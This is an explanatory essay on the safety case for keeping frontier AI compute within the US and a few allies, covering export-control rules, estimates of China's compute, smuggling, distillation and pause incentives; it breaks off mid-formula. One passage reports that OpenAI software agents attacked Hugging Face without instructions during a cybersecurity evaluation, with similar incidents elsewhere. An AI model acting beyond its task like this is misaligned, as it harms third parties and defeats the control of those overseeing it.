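# The safety case for keeping frontier AI compute within a few allied states

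## What is proposed, and why might fewer frontier states be safer?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of it is in data centres full of specialised chips. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, has restricted sales of the most advanced of these chips to China. Export controls forbid sending listed goods or technology to named destinations or users without a licence. Governments usually justify them by military advantage. Some people whose main worry is AI itself also support them because they think the world is safer if only the United States and a few allies can train frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability that any developer has reached.

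Proponents argue that with few frontier states (states where at least one developer can train a frontier model), a slowdown would require fewer parties to agree and fewer sites to be inspected. The leading states could then spend time on safety, and governments that would handle dangerous capabilities badly would acquire them later or not at all. Critics dispute every step, though both sides start from the same facts about how developers make these models and where the chips come from.

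### What it takes to train a frontier model

The technical inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and compute. During training, a program processes a very large body of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions gradually improve. The error falls smoothly as compute grows, following a power law in which the error is roughly proportional to C^(−α), where C is the compute used and α is a small positive number. Each further cut of a given percentage therefore requires multiplying compute by about the same factor. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard early treatment of the subject, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010.

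Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the computation used to train two OpenAI models. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the NPT is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) GPT-2, released in 2019, took about 2 × 10^21 arithmetic operations, and GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase possible by 2030. It would require AI chips equivalent to tens of millions of Nvidia H100s, 5 gigawatts of power (about the demand of a city of a million people), and hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. No university or start-up can raise that much money, so a regulator of frontier training would have perhaps five to ten companies to watch.

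All of this assumes that capability will keep depending on very large, concentrated training runs. Belfield says his proposals lose much of their motivation if scaling stops working, if algorithms improve enough to replace chips, or if developers learn to spread a training run over many small sites.

### Why states can control chips but not ideas

Once someone publishes an algorithm or a dataset, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and no government can recall the copies. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. According to Sastry and colleagues, chips differ in four ways. Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power; 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts even before networking and cooling. Chips are excludable because whoever holds them can keep others from using them, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot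 do another. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed and memory. Finally, very few firms produce them.

Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips; Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre processors above 90 per cent. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips. In 2020 it held about 90 per cent of the market for making other companies' chips at the finest scales, and Samsung of South Korea held the rest. To print circuits that fine, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands builds and which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The finished processor is packaged with high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it working. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory, and Micron of the United States makes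 most of the rest.

The market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and some have changed since. Google and Amazon, for instance, now design their own AI chips. But TSMC makes those chips too, so competition in design has done little to reduce concentration in the stages that matter most for control. Belfield compares the AI chip supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers worldwide, with nuclear technology. Each dual-use good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the group of states that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59. A handful of governments can therefore decide who may buy, but the United States cannot decide alone because it needs Dutch and Japanese consent on equipment and Taiwanese and Korean consent on production.

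### Which states, and how far to go

In this debate, "a few allied states" means the United States, the partners that join it in supplying or restricting advanced chips (chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea), and close partners such as the United Kingdom. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) adds Germany for its role in supplying equipment and materials, and estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain.

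However, states that supply chips do not necessarily have many themselves. In practice, most of the allies help to restrict access to compute, while the United States has most of it. The four leading frontier developers that O'Keefe lists (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) are all American or American-owned, as are the four largest cloud providers. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House report, via *Fortune*, that puts the US share of the world's compute at 74 per cent. China's best models trail the American ones by roughly half a year, so whether it already counts as a frontier state depends on how close to the frontier a state must be.

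People who speak of keeping compute within this group may mean any of three policies, and the differences matter for safety.

The narrowest policy denies advanced chips to China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, set it out in a letter of 27 July 2026. According to a Portuguese-language news report, *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), he wants the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment for making them. He argues that China's own chip production is limited and that models improve with more compute, so China cannot build models stronger than the American ones without American chips.

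A broader policy limits every state outside a trusted group. The most ambitious attempt was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025. The rule covered exports of the most powerful chips to every country and sorted countries into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, days before anyone had to comply. Milder proposals remain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that the United States build secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia while ensuring that neither overtakes the United States in compute. In the same paper, it proposed giving other countries useful AI applications so that fewer of them want frontier compute of their own.

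O'Keefe and Belfield would also restrict other states, but a state could avoid the restrictions by meeting certain conditions. Under O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and coordinate export controls so that non-members cannot undercut them. Most states willing to accept these terms could join, though O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would let a state import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier training. The number of frontier states could grow under both proposals, provided the new ones followed the rules.

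The most far-reaching policy would concentrate training in one joint project. Belfield's fourth institution is a public-private partnership led by the United States with its allies. It would start as a pilot, grow with results, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects run by technology companies or by a single state. Sastry and colleagues list a joint "megaproject" among the mechanisms that control of compute would make possible, but they disagree among themselves about which of these mechanisms, if any, are desirable.

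Denying China compute does not affect the race among American companies, which are the ones at the frontier. A joint project would end that race and leave one organization without a comparable rival. Evidence for one of these policies does not necessarily support another.

### Five claims and what each takes for granted

The safety argument consists of five logically independent claims, each of which depends on a premise that its supporters often leave unstated.

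**A pause is easier to agree on with fewer states.** A pause is a halt, agreed or unilateral, to training models above a stated capability or amount of compute. A state that stops while another continues gives up progress and may lose its position, so each frontier state needs to be confident that all the others will stop too. If, for illustration, each state had a 0.9 probability of keeping its word, independently of the others, an agreement between two states would hold with probability 0.81, and one among ten with probability 0.35.

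The argument assumes that the number of parties matters more than who they are, but two rivals who distrust each other may find it harder to agree than five allies would. Controls also reduce the number of states that must agree to a pause only if the excluded state cannot catch up during it. If China can catch up, a pause without it is unsafe by the argument's own reasoning, so China must still agree, and the controls will have given it a grievance. Kumari reports that Amodei himself regards a broad agreement to slow AI development as much harder than narrower ones, because the incentive to defect could be enormous.

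**Concentrating compute makes it easier to verify that each party to a limit is keeping it.** Governments can see large data centres from above, and they can require chip registers and usage reports. Belfield describes a technique in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

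The premise conflates two kinds of concentration. Inspection is easier when chips are in a few large sites, whichever country those sites are in. Keeping chips in a few states helps those states' governments supervise their own companies, but it does not give China any new way to inspect American data centres. Controls may make inspection harder if they push chips into smuggling networks or encourage a separate Chinese supply chain, and Sastry and colleagues list diversion, evasion and decoupling among the risks. They also note that a satellite image of a data centre does not show which model is running inside, and that some sites may be underground. O'Keefe concedes that nobody yet knows whether monitoring and enforcement are possible at a cost that member states would accept.

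**A lead gives time for safety work.** The lead is how far ahead, in time, one state's best models are of equally capable models elsewhere. A developer well ahead of its rivals has less reason to release quickly and can test for longer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their designers intend. He wants this time without giving up the American lead, which, according to Kumari, he treats as the limit on how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

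By current estimates, the American lead over China is too short to allow a delay of one or two years unless the lead grows or China slows as well. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global risks, puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind, even though the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to expect China to slow somewhat if the United States does. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and methods, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would trail by 13 to 14 months without that help. They have less to learn from when American companies hold back new models. ChinaTalk expects limits on American compute or research methods to use up part of the lead but not all of it.

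A longer lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety. It could as easily use the time to build products or weapons, or to get further ahead. The lead must also be visible and fairly certain, because a government that believes its rival is one month behind will act on that belief even if the real gap is larger.

**Denying access to compute keeps dangerous capabilities from careless or hostile governments.** In his July letter, Amodei said he feared that the Chinese Communist Party and other governments could use AI to gain permanent military superiority and carry out extremely severe repression. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) instead aims chip controls at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states that might use AI to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. It proposes tracking the location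 of every high-end chip and stopping smuggling, much as governments account for fissile material, and describes this as an interest all nations share. On that reasoning, China could be a partner in the controls rather than a target of them.

Denial works only if training a frontier model at home is the main way for a government to obtain the capability, and there are at least four other ways. A government can use remote access, renting computing power in a data centre abroad without owning or importing the chips. It can steal a model's weights. Its companies can use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy part of its ability, which Amodei's letter describes as a partial way around the chip bans. It can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are available for anyone to run. According to 80,000 Hours, most leading Chinese developers publish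 their best models in this form. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen, a quantity that export controls are poorly suited to stopping. Denial is therefore more likely to prevent large-scale uses, such as surveillance of a whole population, than to stop a single laboratory from getting help with a pathogen.

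**The states that keep the compute govern it better.** The safety case depends on this claim more than its supporters usually acknowledge, since transferring control of a dangerous technology helps only if the new holders are safer than the old ones. O'Keefe counts ethics and safety among the fields in which the United States and its allies lead. Amodei argues from the type of regime that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI against their own citizens and other states, and that democracies are less likely to.

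The premise requires that the allied states be democratic and that their companies avoid accidents, but the first does not establish the second. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's software agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. This episode at an American company did more than any other to persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace. He writes that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. O'Keefe says that his scheme probably works best if private companies do most frontier development and member states regulate them in good faith. He is not confident that either condition will hold, because governments may develop such systems themselves or regulate national champions leniently.

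### Victory, leverage or a halt

People who accept all five claims can still disagree about what the compute is for. Some want the allied states to win, some want them to negotiate from a stronger position, and others want everyone to stop.

The language of victory is most common in government and industry. Kumari quotes President Trump's argument against slowing down, that "whoever wins AI wins". In January 2025 Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the AI war, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Yet *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published with Hendrycks and Schmidt two months later, describes an outright bid for dominance as a danger to every state, and one that rivals would respond to with sabotage. Its goal is to keep the Western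 world at the forefront, well short of a monopoly, and it rejects voluntary industry pauses as unable to change the competition.

Amodei's 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was mainly about the benefits of AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he described the earlier essay as a sketch of what AI could contribute to biology, economic development and peace, and shifted his emphasis to the risks. According to Semafor's summary, he advised democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, with controls on chip exports to China as one of the means.

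By September 2026, Amodei was also presenting export controls as a route to negotiation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that a wider American lead over the next three to five years could give the United States and China more room to agree on limits. He would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and might later seek a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked the United States to maintain export controls while it talks to China.

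O'Keefe and Belfield also treat compute as leverage, though over a wider set of states. Under their proposals, states that regulate well would get access to chips and lose it if they broke the rules. O'Keefe models the early stage on COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War, and adds that members would need procedures to restrain the most powerful among them from acting alone.

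Advocates of a halt use the same facts about chips for a different purpose. They need to know where the compute is so that governments can stop its use for more capable models, in both the United States and China. One of these advocates, a Californian research group called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has drafted a treaty for such a halt.

The three goals have different requirements. Victory requires a lasting lead but no agreement. Leverage works only if China expects something in return for accepting limits, so Washington must be able to relax the controls credibly as well as tighten them. For a halt, governments would have to restrict mostly American chips if the figure of 74 per cent is even roughly right, so a policy that only denies chips to others would leave most of the task undone.

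### The main objections

Among the argument's critics, Transformer, a publication on AI policy, says that companies have promoted the idea of a race with China out of self-interest, and that this has undermined international cooperation. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused Amodei of trying to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. An opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, calls it contradictory to ask the United States to slow down and widen its lead at once, and doubts that any outsider could measure the speed of AI self-improvement the way satellites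 once counted missiles. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a lead would consist of, how long it would last, and how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination. Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute, but warn that it could centralise power, and that better algorithms and small specialised models could make it less effective over time.

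## Have chip controls kept other states away from the frontier?

The safety argument assumes that chip controls can keep other states from training frontier models. Four years after the first American rule, China has several million H100-equivalents of compute. (This unit counts AI chips by how many Nvidia H100s would match their performance.) Much of this compute is American hardware that Chinese companies bought before a rule forbade it, smuggled in, or rented abroad. The controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but so far China has stayed close behind the frontier.

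### What each rule required

BIS issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, it banned exports to China of any AI chip at least as capable as the Nvidia A100, a product from 2020. The rule's two criteria were arithmetic performance and network bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia therefore reduced its chips' bandwidth, left their arithmetic performance almost unchanged, and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before BIS stopped the sales.

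The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its chip controls in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), effective from 17 November, set much stricter limits on arithmetic performance, and a companion rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the controls on chipmaking machines. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic performance but a great deal of memory bandwidth. That made it poor for training but very good for inference, the running of finished models. China had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025.

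In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory as one item in a long rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which the law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarised in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The memory restriction has since become one of the main limits on Chinese chip production.

Two more rules followed in January 2025. The worldwide AI diffusion rule, published on 15 January, covered the weights of certain AI models as well as chips. BIS abandoned it shortly before 15 May, when exporters were due to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 16 January, BIS published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires the factories that make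 and package chips to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise.

Over the next year and a half, the United States both tightened and loosened its rules. In April 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for the H20. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way to sales of the much stronger H200 by having BIS review licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. Exporters must also show that the sales take no factory capacity away from American customers, and the recipient must screen its own users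 so that prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying in order to protect China's own chip industry.

Throughout this period, a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy for use in Shanghai. The October 2023 rule had forbidden exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not specify whether this included renting out computing time. Earlier BIS advice suggested that it did not. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that providing computational capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS now says that its 2023 rule covered such rentals all along.

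The US Bureau of Industry and Security addressed renting directly in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule released on 16 November 2026 that took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to any data centre abroad that supplies significant compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. ChinaTalk converts this to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between buildings.

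Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to these countries are exempt if the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter reports them. Exports to about 40 countries already needed such licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule also narrows the ways factories can clear chips for Chinese designers, and it formally repeals the diffusion rule.

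### How much compute China has

No government or company publishes a reliable total for China's AI compute. Analysts estimate it by adding up chips that Chinese companies bought legally, chips made by Chinese firms, smuggled chips, and chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

ChinaTalk's April count estimated the compute available to China's AI companies source by source. It took legal purchases mainly from estimates based on Nvidia's and AMD's accounts, and domestic production from company reports and estimates of Huawei's shipments. For smuggling and renting, it ran simulations that drew each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range many thousands of times. It arrived at about 460,000 H100-equivalents bought legally, 904,000 made in China, 452,000 smuggled and 1,026,000 rented, or 2.8 million altogether, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk analyst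 instead estimated how much compute the companies would need for the models they train and serve, and also got 2.8 million. He described his method as the less precise of the two, so the match adds only a little confidence in the total.

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a higher total. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian-language report based on *South China Morning Post* coverage, gives it as 4.6 million H100-equivalents, rising to 8.8 million in 2027. Rented compute makes up about 1 million of that now and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Other press accounts put the rented share at about 24 per cent and the smuggled share at about 22 per cent.

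The most detailed work on smuggling is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It estimates the amount of compute smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI lowers this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators find about a quarter of the total, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a median of 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. It gives 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range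 of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

That range is wide mostly because the detection rate could be 10 per cent or 80 per cent. The two methods also provide a weaker check on other estimates than they seem to, since Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on an earlier CNAS model of the grey market. Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is what one would expect if exporters were hiding shipments of restricted chips, though it covers only one route.

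| Estimate | China's total (H100-equivalents) | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | about 2 million, without rented compute | not counted | 660,000 (a third) |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.03 million (36%) | 452,000 (16%) |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 4.6 million | about 24% | about 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 6 million (implied) | 1.2 million (a fifth) | no separate figure |

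The percentages differ more than the underlying amounts. Epoch AI counts only chips inside China, so smuggling makes up a third of its total. The same 660,000 would be a smaller share of a total that included rented chips. Epoch AI also estimates more smuggled compute than ChinaTalk because it assumes about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

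ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share of Chinese compute fell from more than a third in April to about a fifth in November, but its estimate of the amount rented did not fall. In November it put rented clusters at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 6 million if those clusters make up all the rented compute. The share fell because the estimated total roughly doubled, partly because of a new model of Chinese compute and partly because of new chips. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These gaming and design products fall just under the export limits.

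Some of this compute is more useful for training than the rest. A frontier training run needs many good chips in one place, and rented clusters are much larger than most of those that use Chinese chips. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that rented chips provide about a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models. Estimates in H100-equivalents also understate China's capacity to deploy AI, because they measure only arithmetic performance. China's 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 may be better than an H100 at serving a finished model to users.

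### Why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in chips

China would be about 13 months behind if the roughly 16-fold American advantage in compute were all that mattered, according to researchers cited by 80,000 Hours. The actual gap is about half that, and the Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation.

A developer distils a model by sending it a great many questions, recording the answers and any reasoning it displays, and training its own model to reproduce them. This avoids most of the compute needed to find good solutions by trial and error. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* notes that several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

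The Institute estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, and that this is worth as much to Chinese companies as four times their present number of chips. The two statements agree if the lag grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so 13 months works out at 3.25 months per doubling:

lag in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

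If China had four times as many chips, the ratio would be 4 instead of 16. The difference is two doublings, or six and a half months.

The calculation is sensitive to the ratio, and other estimates of it are much lower. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the American share of advanced chips at about 75 per cent in 2024 and China's at 15 per cent, a ratio of 5. ChinaTalk's April count gave China 2.8 million of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so even if the United States had all the rest, the ratio would be about 6. At those ratios, the formula gives a lag of seven and a half to eight and a half months from compute alone, leaving only a month or two to be explained by distillation. American companies have added a lot of compute since these estimates, so a ratio of 16 may be right for late 2026. But models take months to train, so a recent rise in the ratio would not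 yet have had its full effect on them.

Chinese companies also make up for missing chips by using compute more efficiently. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan pointed out that they concentrate on efficiency partly because they lack compute and capital. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 for needing fewer chips than its American rivals. Efficiency probably explains some of the difference between 13 months and six and a half, so the Institute's figure is better read as an upper estimate of what American companies could gain by preventing distillation.

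These numbers matter for the safety argument because chip controls affect only part of the lead. If distillation is as powerful as the Institute thinks, American developers could add several months to the lead by protecting their models, without any new export rule. If it is weak, the present lead depends mostly on compute, and a large increase in chip sales would shrink it faster.

### What the November rule could change

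In ChinaTalk's model, the rule on rented compute would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028 for every ten percentage points of rented compute it stops. The delay is the extra time Chinese companies would need to reach a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, including clusters they rent abroad.

The share of rented compute that the rule stops depends on how much it legally covers, how many licences BIS grants, and how much leaks to Chinese users through intermediaries. Suppose the rule covers 95 per cent of rented compute, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and 40 per cent of the remainder leaks. The rule would then stop about 46 per cent (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6), and the delay would be around five months. Uncertainty about these three factors accounts for about half the spread in ChinaTalk's results.

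ChinaTalk thinks the legal coverage is nearly complete, with two gaps. The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese firm could rent chips in Virginia, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The second gap, which may be larger, is an exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two biggest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from one technology company with a popular short-video platform, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance uses chips both to recommend videos and to train models, so BIS would have to work out which chips are used for each purpose.

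Leakage is harder to estimate. US federal authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Epoch AI lists it among the largest suspected cases of diversion. Host governments can help limit leakage. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours.

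ChinaTalk expects the delay in model capability to be smaller than the delay in compute, because Chinese developers can still distil American models, learn from others' work, or steal weights. But they would need compute to serve a distilled or stolen model to many users, and the threshold is low enough to affect that too.

The first reports after the rule suggest that it has had some effect. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had delayed a release for lack of chips, and that data centres in the region had spare capacity. On the research firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, but recent changes to its tests had lowered Chinese scores. Tom's Hardware also suggested that the gap in models could grow to nine months, but this assumes that American companies also succeed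 in limiting distillation. A few weeks of evidence is too little to separate the effect of the rule from that of limits on distillation.

### Have the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that the controls gave China both a reason to make its own chips and a market for them. Good evidence supports part of this argument. Chinese companies had produced about 904,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's April count, of which Huawei made about 700,000, all since the start of 2024. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's Ascend chips. Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 suggests that it now values its domestic industry enough to give up better foreign chips.

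Chinese chip production has nonetheless fallen further behind American production. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Huawei produced about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, and expects that share to fall to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei may well be making more chips every year, but Nvidia's output is growing faster. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States.

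The gap in chip speed has followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018, but only three times as fast by the time of Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Feith now puts Nvidia's advantage at five to eight times and thinks it could reach 17 times by 2027. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, has been unable to move beyond the 7-nanometre generation because it cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

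Memory is an even tighter limit in the short run. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16 per cent of the AI chips that Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes. As stockpiles run out, Huawei could have the capacity to make more processors but not the memory to finish them. The shortage should ease in 2027 and 2028 if CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, can produce high-bandwidth memory in volume.

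The claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking applies mainly to the ban on selling finished chips, which pushes Chinese buyers towards Huawei. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory slow it down, and so far their effect has been stronger. Selling more finished chips would not necessarily slow China down. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If the safety case depends on the next few years, slowing Chinese chipmaking would not justify giving China that much computing power. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the late 2030s has more reason to worry about the chip industry that China is building in the meantime.

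### Why other states are not at the frontier

Chip controls do little to explain why countries other than the United States and China are behind the frontier. France and South Korea are allies, and American rules have not limited how many chips their companies can buy. Yet neither Mistral, the best-known French developer, nor the Korean companies that train large models, such as Naver and LG, compete with the American leaders. Tom's Hardware's account of the Artificial Analysis index names only American companies between the top score and the best Chinese one.

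Lack of money is the most likely reason that states such as France and South Korea have not reached the frontier. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Stanford University figures that put private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 23 times the Chinese figure. It also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. No French or Korean developer has comparable backing, or a cloud business large enough to fund spending on that scale. A shortage of talent is a weaker explanation. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, which suggests that France produces the researchers but that the best-funded laboratories have often hired them. South Korea dominates the production of high-bandwidth memory, but this has not made it a frontier state.

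The United Arab Emirates faces different constraints. It has money and energy, so access to American chips is a large part of what its developers lack. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates unless the transaction involves only approved entities. Washington can therefore allow large data centres there and still decide who uses them. But even with unlimited chips, the Emirates would have to recruit most of its leading researchers from abroad.

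China has more of the other inputs than any of these countries. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, and China is adding electricity supply for data centres faster than the United States. Its developers do have less money. 80,000 Hours puts the combined revenue of the six leading ones at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls also make compute around 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies.

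One state is at the frontier if the frontier means the best models available today, and two are if it includes countries six to nine months behind. Chip controls probably affect whether China is the second, and they may keep the United Arab Emirates from becoming a third. Most other states would be absent even without the controls, because training a frontier model costs more than their companies or governments have been willing to spend.

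## Is a pause easier to agree when fewer states can train frontier models?

Few states besides the United States and China would be near the frontier even without chip controls, so the controls affect how far China trails much more than how many states a pause must include. Reducing that number would make a pause easier in the simplest model, where one violation ruins the pause for everyone. In other models, the number of states matters less than how hostile they are, and in some, a larger number helps.

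### When one violation ruins the pause

Suppose n states can train frontier models, and a pause protects anyone only if all of them keep it. A state that holds back pays a cost c, the commercial and military advantage it gives up. It gets a benefit b, the danger avoided, only if the other n − 1 states hold back too. If each of them does so with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that they all do is p^(n−1). Holding back is worthwhile when

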